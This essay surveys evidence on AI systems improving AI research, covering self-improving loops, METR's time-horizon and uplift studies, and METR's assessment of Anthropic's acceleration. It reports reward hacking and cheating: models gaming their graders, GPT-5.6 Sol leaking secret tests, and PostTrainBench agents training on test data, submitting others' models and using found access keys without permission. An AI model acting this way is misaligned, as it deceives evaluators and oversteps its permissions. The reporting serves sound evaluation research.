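AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, improves algorithms instead of its own code. People give it a program and a way to score programs automatically. Google's Gemini models propose edits, and the system keeps a varied collection of the best programs as starting points for more edits.

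Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had sped up one important step in training Gemini by 23%. This cut Gemini's total training time by only 1%, because that step takes up about a twentieth of the training. AlphaEvolve also produced a program for scheduling jobs in data centres, which recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources.

AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so by cutting Gemini's training time by 1%, it has helped train its own successors. The saving frees a little compute, but it doesn't make the next version 1% better at finding savings, and any further gain has to come from a different saving.

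Sakana AI's *ShinkaEvolve* describes a similar system that aims to test far fewer candidate programs. The system found a record solution to a circle-packing problem, which shows that the search works but does not directly affect how anyone trains a model.

### What people kept fixed

| System | What it changes | What people kept fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Gödel machine (theory only) | Any of its own code | The initial goal and axioms |
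| Darwin Gödel Machine | The harness of a coding agent | Language models, benchmarks, diagnosis prompt, rule for choosing parents, number of rounds |
| Hyperagents | Task agent and improver | Language models, tasks, scoring, number of rounds and, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents |
| SEAL | Weights, through notes it writes | Starting model, passages, questions, reinforcement-learning method, number of rounds |
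| AlphaEvolve | Algorithms for problems that people choose | Problem, scoring program, language models, compute budget |

In each of the practical systems, people chose the goal and the grader. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues did this deliberately, partly so that hyperagents couldn't raise their scores by rewriting the test. Chen, Zhu and Zheng looked closely at 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursive self-improvement. In 14 of them, the system does change its own evaluator, rubric or tests, and 8 of those 14 report no fixed outside standard for checking the changes.

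### How loops stall or go wrong

Weak feedback can make a loop appear to improve when it isn't. If a loop tests 99 changes that make no difference, some will still seem to beat the current best because scores vary by luck. Chen, Zhu and Zheng calculate that the loop will accept about four of them on average. If the luck in each score is independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 3 points, the final system will appear about 7.5 points better than the first. A test on fresh tasks would show no gain on average.

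Real loops usually do better than this, but their scores on the tasks that guide them can still overstate the gains. The Mendel Gödel Machine, another evolving coding agent, went from 50.8% to 93.2% on the 60 tasks that guided its evolution, a gain of about 42 points. It gained 10.0 and 13.3 points on two benchmarks it had not used, which are worthwhile but much smaller improvements.

If a grader consistently makes the same mistake, a loop may learn to exploit it. In a robotics project by Jiaming Wang, the program that checked whether a robot had reached its target drew a sphere around the target, and the agent learned to stop exactly on the sphere's surface. New skills kept passing the loop's tests, but the robot never completed its target task in 123 rounds.

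Language models used as graders have a similar problem. In an experiment by Chenyu Zhou, a model judged its own answers while it trained. The share of answers it approved rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at 20%. Judges from other model families also accepted many of the wrong answers, so switching to a different judge isn't a reliable fix. Running code or comparing answers with known solutions is safer, but many open-ended tasks allow neither.

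A loop can also lose the variety it needs to keep improving. If a model uses a method in 1% of its answers, a random sample of 100 answers has a 37% chance of not including it. A successor trained only on that sample may never use the method, even if it is the only one that would solve some later problem. Ilia Shumailov and co-authors showed in *Nature* in 2024 that models deteriorate when each one is trained on the previous one's output.

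Archives protect systems that edit code from a similar loss. When Zhang, Zhao and colleagues removed the archive, so that every new hyperagent replaced its parent, the median score on paper review stayed at zero. They report that even with an archive, improvement levels off within a few hundred rounds, and suggest that this may be because the tasks and the feedback never change.

### Which results show second-order improvement?

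In their September survey, Wu and colleagues found that systems had become better at improving themselves only in limited settings. They say the main constraints are the quality of feedback, interactions between changes and the need for independent checks.

The audit by Chen, Zhu and Zheng shows how limited the evidence is. Researchers claim a better improver in 26 of the 90 studies, and they report some relevant comparison in 23 of those. Only 4 studies run an earlier and a later improver with the same starting system and budget.

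Two improvers should be compared on identical starting systems, because some systems are easier to improve than others even if their scores are the same. Suppose any improver would raise system A's score by 0.1 points and system B's by 0.8. If the old improver worked on A and the new one on B, the new one would look eight times as good, although the two were equally good. Repeating the run wouldn't reveal the mistake if each improver worked on the same system every time.

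The later improver did better in three of the four properly controlled comparisons. In the fourth, which tested a 2024 system called STOP, the self-improved improver helped with GPT-4 but not with the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng did not count the transfer experiment in *Hyperagents* as a comparison of this kind, because it transferred the task agent along with the improver. But they froze their sample on 17 October, and the version of *Hyperagents* dated 3 November transfers the improver alone. This resolves their objection about the starting system, but not the question of equal compute. The newer experiment is probably the clearest evidence so far that improvements to an improver can carry over to a new field.

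Showing that improvements compound would be harder. Researchers would have to repeat the controlled comparison over many generations and find that each improver's advantage over the previous one kept growing. In the five-round experiment that Liu and colleagues describe, even the updated improver gained less per round as the experiment went on. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues state that their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

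## How well do AI systems do AI research when tested?

Agents that edit their own harnesses work in small steps, and a benchmark scores each one. Building a better model takes a wider range of skills, including writing training software, gathering data, designing experiments, working out why a run failed and deciding what to try next. An AI system that did all of this well could help a company change how its next model learns, and so contribute to second-order improvement at the level of the company. Much of the independent evidence on these skills comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems.

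### The time horizon

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, in human expert working time, at which an AI agent should succeed at a stated rate. METR calculates it in four steps:

1. It assembles a large set of self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, most of which a program can grade.
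2. It pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as quickly as they can, usually with the same instructions and tools as the AI. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes two hours and another takes eight, it counts as a four-hour task.
3. It runs the agent six times on each task.
4. It fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task.

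The curve is logistic in the logarithm of task length, and one way to write it is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the fraction is 1/2 whatever the value of b. METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours and its 80% horizon at about 70 minutes. Those two readings imply that b is about 0.6. The curve then predicts a 66% chance of success on a four-hour task and a 33% chance on a 40-hour one.

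The curve is quite flat, so the horizon depends heavily on the chosen success rate. Extending the curve to a 99% success rate would give Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 20 seconds. That estimate isn't reliable, because METR would need many more very short tasks to measure such a high rate, and a few faulty tasks could change the result. But it shows how misleading it would be to say that the model "can do" 12-hour tasks.

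A time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, not by how long the agent works. Agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do. A 50% horizon describes average success across tasks of that length, and an agent's chance of success can vary widely from one task to another. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

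The latest values come from METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. This is presumably the task length at which the models succeed 50% of the time, and the length for 80% success would be much shorter.

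### Why the horizon is getting harder to measure

METR estimates the length of task that a model fails half the time, called its time horizon, so it needs tasks that the model fails. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228, and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but the newest models still failed few of the tasks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's time horizon. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March thought this was much too low. In May, METR added a warning that the collection couldn't give reliable measurements above 16 hours.

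The November update adds much longer tasks, but timing people on them is expensive. A single attempt at a 40-hour task costs a week of an expert's pay, and some attempts fail. Most of the human times for the new collection are therefore estimates. If these estimates are consistently too long, every model that does well on long tasks will seem to have a longer horizon than it has.

Measured human times have problems too. METR averages only successful attempts, which makes a task look easier than it is if many people gave up. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) finds that accounting for failed attempts raises the horizons by 28–47%. But METR thinks its times are probably too long for a professional doing equivalent work, because its contractors have never seen the project before. A new freelancer might need two hours for a repair that the program's regular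 maintainer could make in 20 minutes. The robustness check also calculates that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. For Opus 4.6, this would mean anything from about 5 to 28 hours.

Models also cheat on tests, which makes their ability harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same basic harness. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Sol's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and scored these attempts. Counting them as successes would credit the model with work it hadn't done, but counting them as failures might understate its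 ability, since it could perhaps have done the tasks honestly.

The last problem is that the tasks leave out much of a researcher's work, because a program can grade a task only if somebody has specified what success looks like. METR's *Notes* summarise a study in which the maintainers of software projects reviewed AI-written fixes that had passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified, a checked version of SWE-bench. The maintainers would have rejected about half. An agent that received their comments might have corrected many of the rejected fixes, as a human contributor would, but the test score counted them all as successes.

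The gap may be even wider for work inside companies. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the time horizons implied by METR's chart with the companies' own data on real work. At 80% success, the implied horizons were 33 times as long as those at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. The exact ratios deserve little weight, because the implied figures are extrapolations from a capabilities index, not METR measurements, and employees may ask for things that nobody could do. Even so, a week-long horizon does not mean that an AI system can replace a researcher for a week.

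METR now relies on a wider range of evidence, which in the November update includes the longer tasks, work that people have to grade, and a statistical measure of capability called MCI. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that OpenAI's figures on how well its models predict text show a recent break in trend, while MCI and a similar index don't. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens before they answer. If so, a model's rank in a test of research ability could depend on how much it was allowed to write.

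### Giving models research to do

A more direct test is to give an agent a research problem, a fixed budget and a score to improve. The best direct comparison with people is still RE-Bench, which METR published in November 2024 and which supplies some of the tasks for the time horizon. It consists of seven machine-learning problems, such as making code run faster on a graphics processor. METR collected 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 human experts. When agents and experts each had two hours in total, the best AI agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they scored about twice as high as the agents.

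The 2024 agents therefore found a first improvement quickly but gained less than people did from extra time. The models behind them are now far out of date, so the scores are weak evidence of current ability. METR's design, which compares results at several time limits, is still useful because a comparison at any single limit would have been misleading.

PostTrainBench, which Ben Rank, Hardik Bhatnagar and co-authors published in March 2026, comes closer to testing whether AI can build AI. An agent gets ten hours on one graphics processor to train a small base model, which can predict text but has not been trained to follow instructions. The agent finds or writes the training data, chooses the method and runs the experiments. PostTrainBench repeats this with four base models and tests the trained models on seven benchmarks, covering skills that include mathematics, coding and the use of software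 tools.

The best agent, which ran on Opus 4.6, produced models that scored 23.2% on average, compared with 51.1% for the versions that the base models' own developers had trained to follow instructions. The developers had whole teams, far more computing power and no ten-hour limit like the agents', so this isn't a fair comparison between an agent and a person. Agents sometimes beat the developers' versions when the target was narrow. One based on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max trained a small Google model to score 89% on a test of calling software functions, compared with 67% for Google's own version.

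Some agents cheated here as well, by training on the test questions or by downloading a model somebody else had trained and submitting it as their own. Agents also used access keys they had come across to generate training data without permission, which would matter outside a benchmark too.

Anthropic compares its own models on a narrower task. It gives each model a program that trains a small language model and asks it to make the program run faster. Claude Opus 4 made the program run about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it run 4 times as fast.

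This is a very large improvement in eleven months, and because the task stayed the same, easier problems can't explain it. But 52 doesn't measure how much faster research would go, because the starting program leaves a lot of room for improvement, whereas engineers have already optimised the software that trains leading models. For example, AlphaEvolve's large speed-up of one training step cut Gemini's total training time by only 1%. Anthropic's task also has no human score for several days of work, so the result doesn't show how Mythos Preview compares with people given enough time.

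Public competitions offer a way to compare people and agents over longer periods. In the NanoGPT speedrun, contestants try to train a small language model to a set level of accuracy in the shortest time on the same hardware. They cut the record from 45 minutes in 2024 to less than three minutes by the end of 2025. The score is objective, and contestants build on each other's published ideas much as researchers do. METR has analysed which contributions came from people and which from agents. In September, METR (2026) included a cheaper version of the contest among five tasks it gave to Claude Opus 5.5 to find out whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic.

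The contest is also a weaker test of adaptation because its records are published. A model may have seen the winning tricks during training, and in Chollet's terms these would be priors. Applying a known trick is still useful work, since human researchers do the same, but it doesn't show that the agent could have discovered the trick.

AI systems score much lower on other benchmarks. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) describes a benchmark covering eleven fields, including recursive self-improvement and chip design, and reports that the best model scored 12% overall. A low score on a new benchmark doesn't establish a lasting weakness, as the rise from under 1% to 100% on ARC-AGI-3 showed.

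All these research tasks measure performance. PostTrainBench, for instance, rewards an agent for making a small model better at seven known benchmarks. An agent could get a perfect score without producing a model that learns new things more easily. Researchers could test for that by giving each trained model an unfamiliar subject and counting the examples it needed to learn it, but that count would be much less convenient for agents to optimize than a benchmark score.

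### Trials with software developers

Benchmarks test what an AI system does by itself. To measure how much AI helps people, METR ran a randomised trial, published in July 2025. Sixteen experienced developers listed real tasks from large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of about five years. For each of the 246 tasks, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. When they could, most used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Because each developer did some tasks with AI and some without, differences in skill between developers couldn't explain the result.

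Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%. The jobs actually took 19% longer with AI.

The slowdown may have occurred because the developers knew their projects very well and so needed less help, and because the AI often missed the projects' high standards. The developers accepted fewer than half of its suggestions and spent time checking and cleaning up the ones they kept. The mistaken belief is harder to explain. Perhaps working with AI takes less effort, and people confuse effort with time. The result is a good reason to be wary of researchers' estimates of their own uplift, even when they are experts who have just finished the work.

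The trial covered only 16 people, and a beginner on an unfamiliar project might have had the opposite result, so it doesn't show that AI slowed most developers down in 2025. It also doesn't show that AI slows developers down today, because the tools have improved greatly since then.

METR began a larger follow-up in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 jobs, and published the results in February 2026. The table converts changes in time into uplift, so a job that takes 18% less time has an uplift of 1/0.82, or about 1.22.

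| Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
| Follow-up, returning from the first trial | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| Follow-up, newly recruited | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

Taken at face value, neither follow-up result rules out zero effect, but METR thinks the true gain was probably larger than these results suggest. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that some developers refused to take part, or withheld certain tasks, because they expected AI to speed those tasks up and didn't want to risk having to do them without it. Between 30% and 50% of participants told METR they had withheld tasks.

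Suppose a developer has ten jobs that would each take two hours without AI. AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the other six, so it would save four hours out of twenty, or 20%. If the developer submits only those six, the experiment will measure no time saved. Random assignment can't correct this bias, because the developer withholds the other four jobs before METR assigns any.

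The other difficulty was that many developers had begun running several agents at once. A developer might set one agent to work on a bug, turn to something else, and check the result three hours later. The job took three hours but perhaps only 15 minutes of the developer's attention. Timing each job separately can therefore make AI appear to slow developers down even when they get far more done in a day.

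METR could avoid some of these problems by assigning whole weeks to AI or no AI and measuring everything a developer finished. But as the tools become more useful, fewer developers will agree to give them up for a week, and those who agree will probably be the ones who gain least. METR has looked for alternatives, including an analysis of 5,305 records of its own staff working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The records contain the requests and the results, but someone still has to guess how long the work would have taken without AI. METR treats the result of the analysis as an upper bound on the productivity gain, partly because people may ask an agent for work they would never have bothered to do themselves.

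It is also unclear how much coding speed matters to AI research. A researcher who writes code twice as fast may still have to wait a week for a training run to finish, and the idea being tested may not work.

### Judgement and the choice of direction

In its November update, METR tried to test judgement more directly by asking models to design new evaluations of AI systems that it could use in its own research. METR staff then scored the designs. This is real AI research, and doing it well requires judging what is worth measuring and how a model might cheat. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the staff didn't consider any of the AI designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

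AI systems seem to be getting better at AI research. METR rated Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". The bar is presumably lower than what METR would require to adopt a design. There are few such tasks, and the grades depend on the opinions of a small staff, so it's hard to estimate a rate of progress from these results.

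The contrast with coding comes partly from how developers train models. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check each answer immediately. Epoch AI, a research organisation, finds that the measured acceleration in AI capabilities is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where this is possible. Nobody can quickly check whether a research direction was a good choice. Skills that can be checked quickly are easier both to train and to test, so the skills with the most benchmark evidence are likely to be those at which models are unusually strong.

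Choosing what a laboratory should work on for the next year is a different task from designing one evaluation. One way to test it would be to have models and experienced researchers propose projects, give both sets the same staff and computing power, and have judges compare the results without knowing who proposed each project. The trial would take months, and newer models would be available by the time it ended. It would also have to be large, because research advances often come from a few unusually successful projects. If only one proposal in twenty leads to anything important, the result of comparing ten projects from each side would depend mostly on luck.

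## Are AI systems speeding up the laboratories that build them?

An AI system can be very good at coding without making its developer's progress any faster, if writing code was never what held the developer back. To find out whether the whole process has sped up, someone has to look inside a company. METR did this at Anthropic in 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably the main reason. (R&D is research and development.)

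METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse the data.

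The data covered models that Anthropic hadn't released. This matters because a model can help staff build its successor before it is released itself. METR neither asked for nor received access to these models, as Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, so its figures depend on Anthropic's own measurements.

### One score from hundreds of benchmarks

Measuring the rate of progress over several years is difficult because a benchmark that was hard for 2024 models is usually too easy for 2026 models. Epoch AI addresses this with a capabilities index, which combines each model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic keeps its own version, called AECI, which uses about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own.

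The method is item response theory, which psychologists developed for comparing people who sat different exams. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows a curve such as

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where C is the capability of the model, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A computer then finds the values of C, D and a that best fit all the scores at once.

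Suppose an easy benchmark has D = 0, a hard one has D = 3, and a = 1 for both. A model with a capability of 1 should score 73% on the easy benchmark and 12% on the hard one. A model with a capability of 3 should score 95% and 50%, and a model with a capability of 5 should score 99% and 88%. The two stronger models differ by only 4 points on the easy benchmark but by 38 on the hard one. As long as older and newer models share some benchmarks, the method can put them on the same scale.

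The data show the order of the models much more reliably than the distances between them. If three models released a year apart score 100, 110 and 130, the rate of progress seems to have doubled in the second year. But if a different assumption about task difficulty halves every distance above 110, the third model scores 120 and progress was steady. METR tried a range of such assumptions, and most fit the data about equally well.

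When a strong model scores near 100% on a benchmark, a few faulty questions can also change its index score substantially, because on the curve above, going from 98% to 99% takes about 18 times as much extra capability as going from 50% to 51%. METR notes that models are increasingly close to the top of Anthropic's benchmarks.

Even a perfectly measured rise in AECI would show only better performance on benchmarks that Anthropic chose and whose contents it knows. A model could score higher on the index without getting better at problems nobody prepared it for.

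### How much faster?

METR compared the growth of AECI since October 2025 with its growth from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Recent growth as a multiple of the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement, using other evidence too | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be a surprise |

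By the main estimate, Anthropic's models gained about as much on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two. The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include or how to scale their scores. The range of 1.1 to 2.9 is therefore a better guide to what the index alone can establish, and the low end of that range would mean hardly any acceleration.

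METR offers two explanations for the drop from 1.9 to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, which would make its recent growth look too fast and cast doubt on the 1.9. Or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models, which would cast doubt on the 1.4.

Progress may instead have jumped once and then returned to its old rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The more recent internal models make this much less plausible because they continue the steeper trend. Adding them raised the estimate from about 1.7, in one of Anthropic's system cards (the documents that accompany its models), to METR's 1.9.

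The index covers only part of what a model has to do in ordinary work. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's warning that the acceleration may be limited to "well-specified tasks" that a program or a language model can grade. If so, progress on messier work might have sped up less, or not at all. Most of METR's team, but not all, supported the figure of about 2.

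### Compute, staff or AI?

Anthropic was using more compute and more people in 2026 than in 2024, and both help produce better models. But an input explains acceleration only if its own growth has sped up. If training compute had quadrupled every year, for example, it would have contributed to progress throughout without accelerating it. METR examined training compute figures and confidently ruled out faster growth in compute as the cause of the acceleration.

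Staff growth is harder to rule out as a cause of the speedup. One person at Anthropic told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said that researchers used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now try far more ideas with AI. Both could be right about their own teams. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the acceleration came from AI.

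METR concluded that AI had caused most of the acceleration by October 2026, perhaps 80% of it, but that other causes had probably mattered a good deal when the pace first picked up in late 2025. On the simplest reading, if the pace has risen from 1 to 2, AI contributed 0.8 of the increase and the pace without it would be about 1.2. The 80% is a subjective estimate, which METR reached after ruling out compute and weighing interviews and internal data.

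It would be hard to get much better evidence. Applying the check from the board-game example to companies would require two versions of Anthropic with the same model, staff and compute, only one of which used AI. Even METR's trials with individual developers ran into trouble because people didn't want to work without AI.

### Reinforcement learning as a rival explanation

A change in training methods could produce the same break in the trend. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its public index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024. Around that time, developers started relying more on reinforcement learning and on training models to reason at length before answering.

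The blogger nostalgebraist argues in the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that this earlier acceleration was mostly OpenAI's. OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's doubling, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough. Perhaps large-scale reinforcement learning also caused Anthropic's doubling, but arrived there later.

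This is a serious objection, because it shows that a company can double its pace without much help from AI. It is also consistent with METR's own view that other factors mattered in late 2025. But in February 2025, eight months before the break, Anthropic had already released a model trained to reason at length, so the explanation works only if Anthropic took until late 2025 to use the method on a large scale.

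Continued fast growth wouldn't by itself decide between the two explanations, because OpenAI's pace also stayed high after its break. Seeing whether Anthropic's pace keeps rising would help. A better training method that arrived late should produce a new steady rate, whereas AI assistance should raise the rate again as the assistants improve, unless new ideas also become harder to find.

### Evidence that outsiders can't check

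METR may have had good reasons to reject the reinforcement-learning explanation, but it couldn't publish them. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been removed and which findings this affected. The evidence it saw but couldn't describe includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (how much training methods have improved), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

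Anthropic told METR that it made the redactions to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. This reason is believable, because a table showing which methods had worked best would be valuable to a competitor. But the redactions leave the public with only the weaker part of the case. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the company's scaling policy, acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check, and METR writes that readers have to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

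That judgement deserves some weight. METR kept control of its methods and conclusions, doesn't accept payment from the companies it assesses, and has criticised Anthropic's reports before. But it depends on companies for access, and says it could lose some of that access if it criticises redactions. One member of the team had discussed a job at Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and it dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety midway through the assessment.

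Seeing the hidden evidence might not have settled the matter, because METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain. Outsiders can't know whether they would have interpreted it the same way, so it seems reasonable for them to allow for a wider range than METR's 1.3 to 3. They have reason to be even less confident about AI's share, because METR's detailed reasons for the 80% are almost entirely redacted, whereas outsiders can at least argue about the index.

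### What Anthropic reports about itself

Anthropic reports that by May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged into its main codebase, up from a few per cent before Claude Code came out in February 2025. It also reports that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

In March 2026, Anthropic also polled 130 people on its research teams. The median respondent thought they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without AI. By October, informal Slack polls, in which staff voted with emoji, averaged about 12 times for the most capable internal model. METR treated the Slack polls as very loose evidence.

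There is good reason to discount such estimates, because the developers in METR's first trial believed AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down. Anthropic says the true uplift in March was probably somewhat below 4x. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* criticizes the company for not explaining exactly what it asked or how long people spent answering.

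The wording of the question matters because people can report different gains in speed and value. In METR's May survey (2026), participants reported that AI tools made them a median of three times faster but increased the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2 times. For example, a researcher might use AI to make a chart in five minutes that would once have taken an hour, but she might not have made it at all without AI.

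### From lines of code to research

Anthropic calls its eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, since it counts lines of code and not how good they are. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to work out what the figure implies. Suppose research output Y depends on code c and on everything else a researcher does, o:

Y = c^β · o^(1 − β).

Economists call this a Cobb-Douglas function. The exponent β is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI, which Kwa puts at about half. If AI helped only with coding, so that the amount of code c rose eightfold and o stayed the same, each person's research output Y would rise by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

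The formula makes an assumption about how easily coding can replace other work, but Kwa finds that changing it makes little difference to the uplift. If extra code is of little use without more thinking, researchers will spend less of their time coding and put the hours they save into thinking. Producing eight times as much code then requires AI to make coding more than 20 times as fast, and the uplift is about 2.8. If code can easily replace other work, researchers will spend nearly all their time coding, so the same increase in code requires AI to make coding only about four times as fast, and the uplift is about 3.1.

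A more serious problem is that a line of code in 2026 may be worth less than a line in 2024, partly because AI may use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's first trial, developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, though this estimate is very imprecise. Kwa's estimate falls to about 2 after allowing for this and for AI speeding up unimportant code more than important code. Some of the extra code is also barely useful. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that diagrams how a project's tasks depend on one another.

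Kwa's central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents, though others at METR disagree with it. The calculation assumes that researchers divide their time to produce the most research. If they write more code because coding has become more fun, the amount of extra code would be a poor guide to its value. Generated code also still has to pass review, which Anthropic says has become a bottleneck.

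| Measure at Anthropic | Multiple | When |
|---|---|---|
| Staff's average estimate of their own speedup (Slack polls) | 12 | October 2026 |
| Code merged per engineer, compared with 2024 | 8 | Second quarter of 2026 |
| Researchers' median estimate of their own output, compared with no AI | 4 | March 2026 |
| Kwa's estimate of uplift from coding agents | 2.5 | Second quarter of 2026 |
| Growth of AECI, compared with its earlier rate | 1.9 | Since October 2025 |

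The first four rows are about people's work, and the last is about how fast the models improve. Uplift should be larger than acceleration, because faster work by researchers doesn't shorten the training runs they depend on. So staff can feel several times as productive while models improve twice as fast, although a true uplift of 12 would be surprising.

### Who chooses the experiments?

Claude's share of the code doesn't show how many of the ideas came from Claude. As METR understands it, AI working without human help can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training a model. But Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life", early hints that it might soon do so.

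Anthropic's most ambitious published example comes from safety research. The company gave a group of agents an open problem, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Results were expected to fall between the performance of the weak supervisor alone and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of this gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of compute.

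The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. A problem with such a clear score suits agents unusually well. The method the agents found also didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

Anthropic studied smaller decisions, using 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had gone off in an unhelpful direction. It showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model's choice or the researcher's was better. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's choice 51% of the time and, five months later, Mythos Preview's choice 64% of the time.

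Anthropic deliberately picked moments when its researchers had chosen badly, so this doesn't mean that Mythos Preview has better judgement than they do. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next step was already strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative because both models faced the same moments. However, a judge from the same family of models might have similar preferences.

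Anthropic replies to people who stress the human role that most progress in AI doesn't depend on brilliant ideas. Researchers make something larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and AI can do much of this work. This is a good reason to think people can keep setting the aims while AI speeds up the rest. It also means that doubling the pace is no evidence that AI could sustain it alone. Anthropic in 2026 looks a lot like the imagined Team, in which copies of a model did most of the work and human managers chose the questions.

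### Google and OpenAI

Google DeepMind has published measured savings from AlphaEvolve, such as a 1% cut in Gemini's training time. These are much smaller than the gains in staff estimates. They cover one system and a few improvements, so they don't show how much AI helps Google's researchers overall.

The chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence and people from Google and OpenAI have also signed a joint statement, reproduced in a newsletter by Clark, an Anthropic co-founder. It says that the leading AI companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research", and that it is hard to predict how much this will accelerate progress. The statement is evidence of what the companies expect, but it doesn't measure what has happened so far. For OpenAI, the 2024 break in the public index is a reason not to infer AI's contribution from benchmark scores alone.

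### Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration

Anthropic has reason to measure acceleration because its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will manage the risks of more capable models, includes a threshold for dramatically faster progress due to AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the version that took effect in July 2026. The threshold is reached only if Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and if it is plausible that the cause is AI's automation of research rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs.

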